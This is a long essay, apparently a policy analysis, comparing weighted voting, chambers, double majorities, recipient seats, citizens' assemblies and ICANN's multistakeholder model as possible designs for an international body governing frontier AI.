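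Governments that have a veto tend to value it more than the chance to pass measures. In December 2018 the US Treasury opposed changes to members' shares, and *Survival of the International Monetary Fund and Global Economic Cooperation* (2019) predicted that the talks might therefore end in an agreement to disagree. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) finds that the United States has let its share fall over the years to make room for new members, while keeping enough votes for the veto.

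China's share of the world economy grew from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, far above its 6% of IMF votes. Many observers say this mismatch is one reason China led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2016. China has 26.4% of the bank's votes, and the United States is not a member. An AI body with fixed voting weights could face a similar split sooner, because shares of computing capacity can shift faster than shares of the world economy.

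Small members can also lose their power when they share a seat with larger ones. The IMF's Executive Board runs the fund's daily business, and most countries share a seat on it as part of a *constituency*, whose elected director casts all of its votes together. Leech examined the 2003 constituency of Spain, Mexico, Venezuela and five Central American countries, which had 92,989 votes. Any two of Spain, Mexico and Venezuela had a majority. Spain and all five Central American countries together had 40,040 votes, short of the 46,495 needed. The five could therefore never change the group's position by voting, even though a director formally represented them.

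Some scholars have proposed a *double majority* for the IMF, under which a decision would need a majority of member countries as well as a majority of the weighted votes. The European Union already uses a similar rule for most of its laws, which need the support of 55% of member states containing 65% of the EU's population. In an AI body that weighted votes by computing capacity, also requiring a majority of countries would stop the largest member from passing decisions with only one or two allies. That member could still veto decisions if it had enough weighted votes.

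### Intelsat: one state plus 12.5%

Intelsat built and ran a global network of communications satellites. When it began in 1964, members' votes depended on their telephone traffic. The founding rules guaranteed the United States at least 50.5% of the vote, which would have let it decide everything alone under simple majority voting.

The members chose a different rule for 14 kinds of important decision, including budgets, contracts, launches and rates. If they could not all agree, the United States needed the support of other members with 12.5% of the votes, which meant winning over some of the Europeans. After 60 days, 8.5% was enough for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. The United States could get that much support without any European government, so Europe could delay those decisions but not block them by itself.

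According to Forethought, the United States could have built a satellite system alone but gave up some control to get the good publicity of an international organisation. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 shifted the terms in the other members' favour by capping the American share at 40%, however much the United States used the system.

This model is attractive for an AI body because it reflects the fact that nothing will work without the leading state, while still requiring that state to persuade others. It could suit decisions on a release standard, which governments can discuss for two months, but a halt would have to be decided much faster. The 12.5% requirement also protects only people whose governments supply those votes, so in a body of rich allies the United States might never have to persuade a poor country of anything.

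### Chambers for seabed mining, seats for nuclear states

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Each member has one vote in the Assembly, but the 36-member Council makes many of the important decisions, including those on mining licences. Since 1994 the Council has had four chambers: four large consumers of the minerals found on the seabed, four large investors in seabed mining, four exporters of the same minerals from land, and a much larger group of developing countries. Substantive decisions generally need two-thirds of the Council, and a majority in any chamber can block them. Three of the four investors can therefore stop a proposal that the other 33 members support.

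Bräuninger argues in *When Simple Voting Doesn't Work* that chambers work best when they contain groups that are essential to the body and want clearly different things. He used data on the preferences of 150 states to predict the Council's decisions between 1996 and 2002 under four voting rules. His model predicted that decisions made through chambers would be more likely to be stable and to have the support of the states that mattered most to the system, but it could not show whether an absent state would join.

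The United States has still not joined the Convention, for reasons that go beyond the lack of weighted voting cited in Forethought's overview. The Nixon administration itself suggested chambers in 1970, according to UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. Accession to the Law of the Sea Convention*. The United States voted against the Convention in 1982 because of its rules on seabed mining. Other governments then revised the rules. Wolfrum (1995), in *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex*, considers this step necessary to make the system more widely acceptable. The United States signed the revised agreement in 1994, but the Senate has never consented to it.

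The United States would have a guaranteed seat on the Council of the International Seabed Authority (ISA), among the large consumers, if it joined. American critics quoted in UNCLOS Debate's *The United States' permanent seat on ISA does not amount for much* say the seat would come with a single vote and, on most matters, no veto. They are right, since the United States would need two of the other three members of its chamber to block a decision. They also argue that American companies can mine the seabed without the country joining. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for such mining under American law. The guaranteed seat has therefore not led the United States to join the Authority or comply with its rules.

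One advantage of chambers for an AI body is that they can represent interests that have little to do with a country's size. One chamber could hold the states with frontier developers, another the suppliers of chips and machines, and a third the countries that depend on foreign models. A release standard would need support from all three. But any chamber could also block a halt, and the first would have only two obvious members, the United States and China. Under the Seabed Authority's rule, a chamber can block a decision only if a majority of its members oppose it, so neither country could block one alone.

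The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, fills its 35-member Board based on both technical standing and geography. Thirteen seats go to the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology and the leading state in any region those ten leave out. The agency's full membership elects the other 22 with regional balance in mind. Each Board member has one vote.

If all 35 members vote, a simple majority is 18, so the 22 elected members can outvote the 13 advanced ones. The budget and the choice of Director General need a two-thirds majority, or 24 votes, so the elected members would need the support of at least two advanced states. Either group may split in practice, but these voting rules give both some protection without giving any country a veto.

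This would be difficult to copy for AI. Nuclear technology is widespread enough to fill 13 seats with plausible candidates. In the AI Index's count of notable models from 2025, only the United States, China and South Korea had more than one, so a ranking of the 13 most advanced AI states would be fairly arbitrary from fourth place down. Reserved seats might still help bring in the United States and China, while a larger elected group represented all other countries.

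The IAEA Board can report a country to the UN Security Council for breaking its nuclear commitments, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto there. If an AI agency relied on the Council in the same way, any of these five countries could veto action against itself.

### Forethought's joint AGI project

Forethought has drafted a treaty for a body that would build frontier AI instead of only regulating it. The project, modeled mainly on Intelsat, would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought says the draft is unfinished and that it does not plan to develop it further, but the draft is unusually specific about votes.

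The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. Taiwan would be left out to improve the chances that China will join later. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project unless it gave permission. Their votes would be proportional to their shares of the project's ownership.

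| Who holds the equity | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries "in good standing", half split equally and half by population | 10% | Apparently only if they join |
| Countries and companies that buy in later | 23% | Countries only |

Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, which the United States would hold alone, so no other member's vote could change the outcome. Intelsat's early members had more influence than this over budgets and contracts. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights (the numbers needed to run a copy), would need two-thirds of the votes. Forethought's summary also requires agreement from two-thirds of the founders (six of nine), but the draft treaty omits this condition.

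The omission matters because equity without votes increases the American share of the votes. Suppose no country holds voting equity from the 10% set aside, and companies buy 12 of the 23 percentage points on sale. Only 78 points then carry votes. The United States has 52 of them, exactly two-thirds, so it could also take major decisions alone. With the founders' condition, it would still need five others, and the four chip-supplying countries could together block it.

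Under the proposal, the nine founders would together hold 67% of the equity. This is just over two-thirds, so if all the equity carried votes, they could take every major decision without any other country. One reader raised a similar objection, that the founders could run the world between them, but mistakenly attributed the 67% to the five English-speaking founders alone.

Forethought's defence is mostly about feasibility. It argues that the United States would probably dominate AI anyway and would not join a project that gave it much less. It adds that a project with a monopoly could slow down at dangerous moments without losing a race, and that sharing control among democracies would make it harder for one government to use AGI to set up a dictatorship. Forethought concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but thinks the arrangement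 may still be the best available.

The draft also contains safeguards that do not depend on Washington respecting a vote. Half of the computing capacity would be outside the United States. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If the technology allows it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the full set. These measures could give the founders, but not non-members, a veto they could physically enforce.

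Non-members in good standing would instead receive part of the profits, access to the models that the project opens to outsiders, and the right to trade in products made with AI. They would also get a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a fair share of newly valuable resources. In return, they must not attack members, or train very large models without permission. Countries that break these conditions would lose the benefits and all AI-related trade.

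Ghana currently has no claim on the profits of any frontier developer. Under this offer, it would get about 0.05% of the equity, which could be a large sum if AGI took over much of the world's work. Sharing the equity would also serve the founders' own interests. Forethought wants non-members to benefit partly so that they have less reason to steal the models or start a rival project.

But the members would decide who is in good standing, and they could amend the treaty. If they cut Ghana off, it could not vote against the decision. The members' reason to keep paying would also weaken over time. Before the project succeeds, other countries can threaten to compete with it or to withhold supplies. Once it is far ahead, those threats are much weaker, just when the largest payments would fall due. The promise about sovereignty has the same weakness.

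Weak states have dealt with this danger before by keeping the right to leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied international organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common in those with majority or weighted voting than in those that required unanimity. They interpret the clauses as insurance against later changes of policy. The right to leave would be poor insurance in a body with a monopoly on AGI, because a country that left would have no other source of it.

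Receiving things that are harder to take back would help non-members. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes letting countries with certified safety rules import advanced chips. A data centre in Accra using these chips would keep running after a dispute with the members, at least until the chips needed replacing.

The treaty could also give non-members a vote on removing a country's good standing, the question that matters most to them. Removal could require a majority in a chamber of non-members, modeled on the chambers of the Seabed Authority. Founders who wanted to cut off Ghana, for example, would then have to persuade other non-members, which could later lose their own good standing.

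## Seats for recipients and affected people

Two large health funds have for years had something similar to guaranteed votes for countries outside the deciding states. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria and the vaccine alliance Gavi both seat the countries that receive help alongside the governments that pay for it.

### The Global Fund's two groups

The Global Fund finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Its by-laws give each of the 20 voting Board members one vote and divide them into two groups of ten (The Global Fund, 2022). The Board was still the same size in August 2026, according to The Global Fund's *Members*.

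| Donor group | Implementer group |
|---|---|
| 8 seats for donor governments | 7 seats for developing countries, one per WHO region and a second for Africa |
| 1 seat for the private sector | 2 seats for non-governmental organisations (NGOs), one from a developing country and one from a developed country |
| 1 seat for a private foundation | 1 seat for an NGO representative who has HIV or comes from a community living with tuberculosis or malaria |

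Implementers are the governments and organisations that run the programmes. Many seats belong to a constituency. For example, Canada, Switzerland and Australia share a seat, according to the Developing Country NGO Delegation's *The Global Fund Board*.

The Global Fund's Board tries to reach consensus. If it can't, any voting member may call a vote, and a motion needs two-thirds of the members present in each group. When everyone attends, this means seven of the ten donor-side members and seven of the ten implementers, so any four members of one group can block a motion. The final vote on a new Executive Director also requires two-thirds of both groups.

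This is a double majority, and it protects recipients much better than a single count would. If all 20 members voted together under a two-thirds rule, a motion would need 14 votes, so ten united donors would have to win over only four implementers, rather than the seven they need under the actual rule. The drawback, which Posner and Sykes describe, is that fewer coalitions can act. Of the roughly one million ways 20 members can vote yes or no, 5.8% would pass a motion under the single count and 3.0% under the two-group rule.

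In the implementer group, the seven developing countries have exactly the seven votes they need, so if they agree, the two NGOs and the person from an affected community cannot change the result. Those three can veto a decision if they persuade one government to join them.

The seats are also not allocated in proportion to people's stakes. More than three-quarters of the fund's money goes to Africa, according to the African Constituency Bureau's *Africa's voice at the 55th Global Fund Board meeting*, but the by-laws reserve only two of the 20 votes for African governments. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would presumably give those governments more votes.

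### Gavi's mixed board

Gavi, which helps poorer countries buy and deliver vaccines, has 18 Board seats for representatives, nine for independent members and one for its non-voting chief executive. Recipient governments and donor governments have five representative seats each. WHO, UNICEF, the World Bank, the Gates Foundation, civil society and research institutes have one each. Vaccine manufacturers have two, one for companies from industrialised countries and one for companies from developing countries.

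Gavi says its independent Board members have no professional connection with its work and bring skills such as investment and auditing. They can question a deal in which every other member has an interest. But the sitting Board appoints them, and they serve in a personal capacity, so they don't represent anyone in the sense used here.

Gavi's five recipient governments hold 18.5% of the 27 votes, so on their own they could block only a decision that needed at least 23. Four implementers on the Global Fund's Board hold only slightly more, 20%, but they can block any decision because the Board counts implementers' votes separately. A reserved seat gives recipients much less power without a separate count.

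Industry seats on Gavi's Board have caused some trouble. Manufacturers know what they can produce and when, which is useful to a buyer, but they also sell to Gavi. In 2012 they gave up their place on the smaller Executive Committee but kept their Board seats, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *GAVI "strengthens governance structure"* (2012).

### What a seat is worth in practice

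It is hard to measure how often these seats change a decision, because boards that work by consensus leave few recorded votes and a threat to block can change a proposal before anyone sees it. The evidence is better on whether delegates arrive prepared, how long they stay, and what they can do when money runs short.

Delegations spend weeks preparing for Board meetings. GFAN (2025), a network of Global Fund advocates, describes them consulting their wider constituencies as the Board's documents come in. The African Constituency Bureau acts as a secretariat for the two African constituencies, and the delegation of developing-country NGOs publishes a summary of the meeting for groups that could not attend. These accounts show serious effort, but they come from the delegations themselves and don't show how much influence the delegations gained.

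Turnover can undo some of the benefit of having a seat. Global Fund board members normally serve two years. On the same day in June, Gavi (2026) recommended appointing a delegate for recipient countries in the Americas and Europe to its Board for 18 months, and a delegate for developing-country manufacturers for three years. One pair of appointments is weak evidence of a pattern, especially as the shorter one may complete someone else's term. Still, a manufacturers' delegate who serves twice as long as a recipient countries' delegate has more time to learn how the Board works.

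Gavi has long known about the weakness. Its *Report to the Board* (2017) called developing countries' participation, particularly on committees, a "work in progress". Its *Governance Committee Meeting Minutes* (2026) record members debating whether an upcoming evaluation should consider replacing the Board's structure altogether.

Then donors cut their funding. The Global Fund had allocated $13.1 billion to countries for 2023–25 but took back $1.43 billion of it, according to Devex's *Global Fund fundraising shortfall hits country allocations*. For 2026–28 it is allocating $10.78 billion, about 18% less than it originally allocated for 2023–25. The Fund's 53rd board meeting centred on which parts of existing grants to prioritize, according to the Developing Country NGO Delegation's *Key outcomes from the 53rd Global Fund Board meeting*. Implementers could have blocked a plan for sharing out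 the cuts, but they had no vote on whether foreign parliaments would send the money.

The United States held one of Gavi's five donor seats in 2025 but lost it after making no pledge for the new strategy period. A Gavi spokesperson quoted in Devex's *Scoop* explained that donors divide the seats among themselves according to their financial commitments. Losing the seat was a mild penalty for a government that was already withdrawing from global health.

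### COVAX

The hardest test of recipients' influence came in 2020, when Gavi, WHO and the vaccine-research coalition CEPI set up COVAX to buy COVID-19 vaccines for the whole world. Richer countries could pay for their own doses, while donors would pay for those of 92 poorer countries through a fund called the Advance Market Commitment.

*COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation commissioned by Gavi's Board, found that a small group designed COVAX, led by donors and industry from the Global North. Gavi's staff made many of the design decisions without input from the Board. They worked this way for speed, and they got a global purchasing scheme running within months, which nobody had done before.

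Recipient countries had seats on Gavi's Board throughout. But CEPI's board had four seats for investors, eight for independent members, and none for recipients, at least under the articles of association that CEPI (2023) later published. A special group for the 92 countries began work in mid-2020, and Cooper and colleagues found that it let them exchange information but gave them little influence over strategy. For about a year, civil society also had to rely mainly on its representatives on Gavi's Board.

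The people who took part in the discussions got several things they wanted. Britain pressed COVAX to admit countries that paid for their own vaccines and later to offer those countries more flexible contracts, which allowed them to reach higher vaccination coverage than donor-funded countries. Manufacturers got governments to take over legal liability for side effects. The evaluators also saw possible signs of industry influence in the secrecy of the contracts and in COVAX's reluctance to push companies to share their technology.

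COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered slightly under 1 billion. Poorer countries came closer to their target of 950 million, receiving 833 million of those doses. COVAX supplied 79% of the vaccine that participating low-income countries received that year. But most of the doses came in the last months of 2021, long after rich countries had vaccinated their old people and health workers.

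More votes for recipients on Gavi's Board would probably not have got them vaccines much sooner. Rich countries had bought up early supplies, and then India halted exports, which cut COVAX off from its most important supplier for poorer countries. The Board could not have reversed either decision. Recipients might have changed what COVAX did control, such as the contract terms for richer members and early help with refrigeration and delivery. They might also have questioned the assumption that rich countries would hold back, which the evaluators consider far too optimistic.

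Later evaluators drew the same lesson about participation. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025) recommends that, "from the outset", any future scheme take input from the countries and civil society groups it means to help. WHO's *Evaluation of the COVAX Facility, COVAX Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2026) stresses inclusive design and early country engagement, and the consultancy Itad calls for meaningful participation in decisions. These views are less independent than they look, because Itad worked on both evaluations and WHO was summarising the second. Cooper and colleagues had trouble getting replies from the 92 countries' representatives and suspected that these officials had too little time. In that case, extra seats would help only if somebody also paid for staff.

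### Two groups for an AI body

A new body that decides who may use frontier models and on what safety conditions could copy the structure of the Global Fund's Board. One group would represent those who control the models, and another would represent the people affected by them.

| Group | Seats | Who would choose the members |
|---|---|---|
| Control | United States and China | Their governments |
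| Control | 4 states that supply chips or chipmaking machines | Their governments |
| Control | 4 frontier developers, at most 2 from one country | The developers |
| Affected | 7 governments of other states, by region | The governments of each region |
| Affected | 1 for hospitals, utilities and other services that use foreign models | Their associations |
| Affected | 1 for people harmed by AI-assisted fraud or attacks | Consumer and victims' groups |
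| Affected | 1 for the general public | Lot |

With the Global Fund's quota, a decision would need seven votes from each group. The United States and two American developers would be one vote short of a veto, and the Netherlands or Japan could supply the missing vote. Without the limit of two developers per country, the United States and three American companies could block any decision. China would be in a weaker position unless two Chinese developers also had seats. The rule for company seats would largely determine the balance between the deciding states, so they would fight over it.

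Choosing members to represent affected people would be harder than it was for the Global Fund. People with HIV knew they were affected and had organised for years before the fund existed. Frontier AI affects nearly everyone, and many people don't know how it affects them. A woman in Accra who loses her savings to a fraudster may never learn that an AI model wrote the messages.

The Global Fund lets each constituency choose its own representative, subject to minimum standards that the Board may set. This method would suit hospitals and electricity companies, which mostly have associations already, and would keep developers from hand-picking friendly critics. But someone must first list the constituencies, and if the founders do it, they can leave out groups likely to oppose them, which is Goodin's agenda problem again. A partial remedy would be to let unrepresented groups petition for a seat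 every few years and let the affected group alone decide on the petitions.

Governments would still hold seven of the ten affected votes, and some might trade their people's protection for surveillance tools. Raising the number of non-government seats from three to four would let the members in those seats block such a deal without any government's help.

### When there is no money to hand out

Donors and implementers both lose if the Board deadlocks, because a donor that wants to reduce tuberculosis in Zambia needs Zambian clinics, and the clinics need the money. But a developer can withhold a model from Ghana without Ghana's cooperation, and a government can order a halt without help from foreign clinics. The affected group would therefore have much less to bargain with, even under the same voting rule.

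Access to markets might replace some of that bargaining power. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. Countries such as India, Brazil, Japan and South Africa would open their combined markets only to companies that accept testing before release and independent audits. Developers would then have a reason to care how the affected group voted. The countries with the smallest markets would depend on the larger ones to include them.

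A deadlock at the Global Fund usually leaves money unspent, but at an AI body the effect would depend on the default, as it would with a high quota. Such a body could adapt the Global Fund Board's rules for no-objection decisions, which have a default of their own. An ordinary motion passes unless four members of one group object, but a motion to refuse funding passes unless four members of each group object, so one group cannot block a refusal alone. If the rule for refusals also covered halts, a halt would stay in force until there was substantial opposition in both groups, so the control group could not lift it alone. If the rule covered access, it would badly hurt the Ghanaian electricity company, because a refusal would stand even if all ten affected members objected. Access rules need the opposite default. For instance, a foreign utility would get a model on the same terms as an American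 one unless both groups agreed to refuse it.

In an emergency, the fund's Chair and Vice-Chair can act together between meetings. The two posts alternate between the donor and implementer groups every three years. If the two disagree, the Chair decides, and they must tell the Board at once why the matter could not wait. An AI body could order a halt this way within hours. But the group holding the chair would have the last word, and both groups would remember which one had it in an important case.

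People affected by frontier AI may also want opposite things, whereas nearly all the Global Fund's recipients want more medicine. A hospital in Lima may want to use Mythos 5 to check its own systems, while a bank across the street may prefer that nobody has it. A group divided in this way can easily produce four votes against a proposal but will struggle to produce seven in favour.

The design therefore seems to fit best where an AI body has something to distribute, such as computing time, reserved access to models or help with testing. It could work for release standards if enough countries with large markets backed the affected group. Its main use in a halt would be to stop the controlling states and companies from ending the halt too early, assuming they had agreed to be bound.

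### A world assembly chosen by lot

Every seat so far belongs to a government or an organisation. Choosing members by lot is a way to fill seats without going through either. In a citizens' assembly, organisers select ordinary people at random, usually with adjustments so that the group matches the population in characteristics such as age and sex. The members hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations.

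Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose such an assembly for the whole world. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister. They wrote in September, days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower progress and promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Their argument runs as follows:

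1. Companies that want to slow down fear that their rivals won't, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other.
2. The two races are linked, because "If we slow down, China wins" is the main American argument against binding rules at home.
3. Each race is a *stag hunt*. Hunters who stay together catch a stag, which is what they all want most, but a hunter who expects the others to wander off will settle for a hare.
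4. The players therefore need assurance more than force. Assurance requires a way to verify what others are doing and a witness whom all of them believe.
5. Evaluators can do the verifying. But the companies engage them and set the danger thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to trust their word.
6. An assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments could be the credible witness.

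The argument depends mostly on the third step. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each country, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If a country thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average, so it should slow down when *p* is above 3/4. A trusted witness could raise *p* past that point. But if racing while the other side slows down is worth 5, the game becomes a *prisoner's dilemma*, and a witness can't help because the country does better by racing even when it is certain that its rival has slowed down.

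Landemore and Tang think the first game is the right one because a reckless lead could ruin the leader too. Their argument works only if governments believe this, and the first reactions were discouraging. *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), an opinion piece in Eunews by campaigners for citizen participation, reports that President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated and that China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering and "vicious competition". An assembly might help to change such beliefs, but it would then be persuading governments rather than serving as a witness.

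It is also unclear whether Beijing would accept a citizens' assembly as a witness, and Tang's part in the proposal won't help. Organisers could not easily draw Chinese citizens by lot without the government's permission, and members who criticised their own government might be punished when they got home. An assembly without Chinese members would leave out more than a sixth of humanity.

In an earlier essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore describes building up to a world assembly in three tiers, so that something exists even if time runs out. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do and never to do, and produce a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft online, with AI systems as facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed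 into a global assembly that could ratify, change or replace the draft. She would like the UN to convene it.

She acknowledges that the first tier has problems. Chatbot users are not a representative sample of humanity, and the models that summarise their answers tend to understate moral differences and can give more extreme answers than the people they summarise. The companies would also be running a discussion about themselves. The later tiers are supposed to correct these problems, but whoever writes the first draft usually has a lasting influence on the final one.

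### The climate precedent

*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) cites one attempt at a world assembly, the Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis, which met online in 2021. Its organisers chose 100 places by lottery, weighted towards more populated areas. Local organisations near each place recruited several candidates, and a second lottery picked 100 members who roughly matched the world's population by sex, age, region, education and views on climate change. The members wrote a declaration, which the organisers presented at the UN climate conference in Glasgow that November.

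The assembly showed that people who share no language and sometimes lack reliable internet can deliberate together if they are given interpreters and equipment. It had little effect on policy. It had no formal role in the negotiations, and no government had promised to respond to it.

Choosing members by lot is much fairer to populous countries than giving each state one vote. An assembly of 100 people drawn at random from the world's population would include about 18 from India, 18 from China and four from the United States. Small countries would often have no members. By the UN's 2023 population figures, the assembly would have about a one in three chance of including anyone from Ghana and a one in five chance of including a Cambodian. With 1,000 members, the chance of including a Cambodian rises to almost 90%, but a lone Khmer speaker would still need the other members to listen.

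Campaigners want the next global citizens' assembly to have a more secure role. Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that a permanent global assembly was being set up, with climate as its first subject. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that began publishing proposals in 2026, wants community assemblies and global deliberation to become part of the UN's work on AI. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) had outlined a similar arrangement, with a core assembly chosen by lot working alongside assemblies that communities organise themselves.

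### Deferring to people one cannot remove

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont makes the best-known objection to giving such assemblies power, which is that everyone outside an assembly would have to defer blindly to its members. Voters can at least choose a politician whose views they share and vote her out later, but they do not choose an assembly's members and cannot remove them.

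Lafont argues that it doesn't help much for the members to resemble the public at first, because deliberation is meant to change their minds. By the last day they may believe things that most people at home reject. A Ghanaian who opposed a halt would have no particular reason to accept one just because a Ghanaian stranger changed their mind after three weekends of lectures. *Can We Save Democracy?*, The Nation's review of Landemore's wider case for replacing elected politicians with assemblies, similarly says that she would rescue democracy by "wringing the democracy out of it".

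One reply is that people outside the deciding states already defer to American and Chinese officials and the heads of a few companies, none of whom they can remove. An assembly in which they had an equal chance of a seat would be better, even if it fell short of an election. Like the reply to Dahl, this argument is stronger for Ghanaians than for Americans, who could lose some of the control they have through elections.

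Advisers can also avoid most of the objection, because nobody has to defer to a recommendation. Lafont herself sees a use for assemblies that help citizens challenge officials and start a wider debate. Landemore expects her global text to bind states only through reputation and pressure, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. In remarks published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang accepts that even an assembly of 10,000 would leave out almost everybody, so Tang wants other ways for people to take part at every level. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* goes further and urges researchers to study lasting publics instead of temporary assemblies.

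The deciding states can ignore advice, as governments did in Glasgow. A national proposal suggests one way to give an assembly some force. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes that 100 randomly selected Americans choose three sets of principles for AI models every two years. Companies could ignore all three but would lose access to federal contracts that require them. A group of countries could likewise require compliance with a world assembly's recommendations in their own public contracts, and their elected governments would remain answerable for that decision.

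Assemblies would also suit some decisions better than others. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a post from August 2026, suggests that they set limits for officials before an emergency and review afterwards whether the officials acted legitimately. Ordinary people cannot meet in the hours before a halt, but they could decide a year earlier what kind of danger justifies one and how soon officials must explain themselves. After a case like that of June 2026, they could ask why an electricity company in Ohio got its access back and one in Ghana did not.

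## Bodies run by companies, engineers and users

The people who run the internet's naming system already know the technology well and control the machines, whereas citizens chosen by lot need time to learn about a technology and cannot switch it off. Since 1998, those operators have largely governed the system themselves through the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California that is probably the best-known multistakeholder body. AI companies have begun to set up joint arrangements, but so far these have few of the checks that ICANN's users and operators have on its board.

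### Who runs ICANN

To open a page whose address ends in .org or .gh, a computer has to find the machines that keep the records for that ending. A short master list called the root zone gives the location of those machines. ICANN manages the list, and a company that wants to run a generic ending such as .org has to sign a contract with ICANN.

ICANN's Board has 16 voting directors.

| Who chooses them | Directors |
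|---|---|
| A nominating committee, whose voters come mostly from the groups below | 8 |
| Organisations that distribute numerical internet addresses | 2 |
| Operators of country endings, such as .gh | 2 |
| Companies that run or sell generic names | 1 |
| Businesses, internet providers and non-commercial users of generic names | 1 |
| The At-Large community, which speaks for ordinary users | 1 |
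| The Board itself (the chief executive) | 1 |

Each of five world regions must have at least one director, and no region may have more than five, leaving aside the chief executive.

More than 180 governments belong to an advisory committee. Their officials cannot be voting directors, but the Board needs 60% of its votes to reject committee advice that no member formally opposes. If it does reject the advice, it must look for a solution both sides can accept.

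The companies that ICANN regulates directly choose only one director, but they have more say in writing the rules. The council that drafts policy on generic domain names votes in two houses, and these companies hold six of the seven votes in one of them. A new policy needs a majority in both houses, so the companies can block it.

### The split in Dubai

Many governments would have preferred to run the internet through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency in which each state has one vote. In December 2012 its members met in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on international telecommunications. Russia and some Arab states wanted the treaty to cover the internet. The final text addressed it only through articles on spam and network security, but an attached resolution called for all governments to have an equal role in governing the internet.

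The members also argued about a clause giving states a right of access to international telecommunication services, which mattered to countries under American sanctions. The clause passed by 77 votes to 33, and the United States announced that it would not sign the treaty.

On the last day, 89 states signed the treaty, including Russia, China, Brazil, Nigeria, Ghana and Cambodia. Another 55 eligible states did not, including the United States, Japan, India, Kenya and every member of the European Union. The majority could do little with its victory, because the treaty binds only states that accept it and ICANN kept its list.

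### Why Washington let go

ICANN managed the list under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which approved each change. In 1998 the government had planned to hand over this role within about two years, but it kept renewing the contract. The conference in Dubai showed how many countries resented this, and Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013 made the arrangement harder to defend.

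In March 2014 the US Commerce Department announced that it would give up its oversight role if ICANN's community could agree on a plan. It ruled out any plan that put governments or an intergovernmental organisation in its place. This gave ICANN's users and operators unusual leverage, since the Board wanted ICANN's contract with the department to end and needed their agreement. Many of them insisted that the Board be accountable to someone else once US oversight ended. The Board resisted their preferred design, which would have made the community ICANN's only legal member, and the two sides settled on a weaker one. Four American states sued to stop the handover, but a judge refused to block it, and the contract lapsed on October 1, 2016.

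Under the new bylaws, five groups make up an "Empowered Community": the address organisations, the country operators, the generic-names organisation, At-Large and the governments' committee.

| Power | Groups that must agree | Objections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a director chosen by the nominating committee | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| Reject the budget | 4 of 5 | 1 |
| Remove the whole Board | 4 of 5 | 1 |

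At ICANN, a group that chose a director can remove that director without the other groups' agreement. If the community rejects a budget, ICANN runs on a caretaker budget, so the dispute does not stop websites from loading. An AI testing office would need a similar default, or its opponents could close it by vetoing its budget.

The reform also strengthened independent review of ICANN's decisions. Any person, company or government directly harmed by a decision can ask a panel to rule on whether ICANN broke its bylaws, and courts can now enforce the ruling. This is close to the all-affected principle, except that it gives those affected a right to complain rather than a vote.

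In the first eight years after the reform, the community never removed a director or rejected a budget. The threat of these powers may have restrained the Board, or the thresholds for using them may be too high for anyone to try. Independent review has a clearer record.

### Eight countries against Amazon

In 2012 the retailer Amazon applied to run the internet domain ending .amazon. Brazil and Peru objected that the name belonged to a region and its people. The United States at first blocked consensus in ICANN's committee of governments but stood aside in July 2013. The committee then advised ICANN to refuse the application, and ICANN's Board did so in 2014.

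Amazon asked for an independent review in 2016, before the handover. In July 2017 the panel ruled for the company by two to one, because the governments had given no reasons for their advice and the Board had not assessed for itself whether good reasons existed. ICANN reopened the case and encouraged Amazon to negotiate with the eight countries of the Amazon basin, but they never reached a deal. In 2019 ICANN let the application go ahead, with a promise from the company to set some names aside for the region.

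Review forced ICANN, a powerful body, to justify itself, which nobody abroad could make the US government do in June 2026. But the party that won was one of the world's richest companies, against governments speaking for the people who live along the river. ICANN now pays for the panel, though each side still pays its own lawyers. If a Ghanaian electricity company were refused access to a frontier model, it would need help with its legal costs before a similar right to review was of much use.

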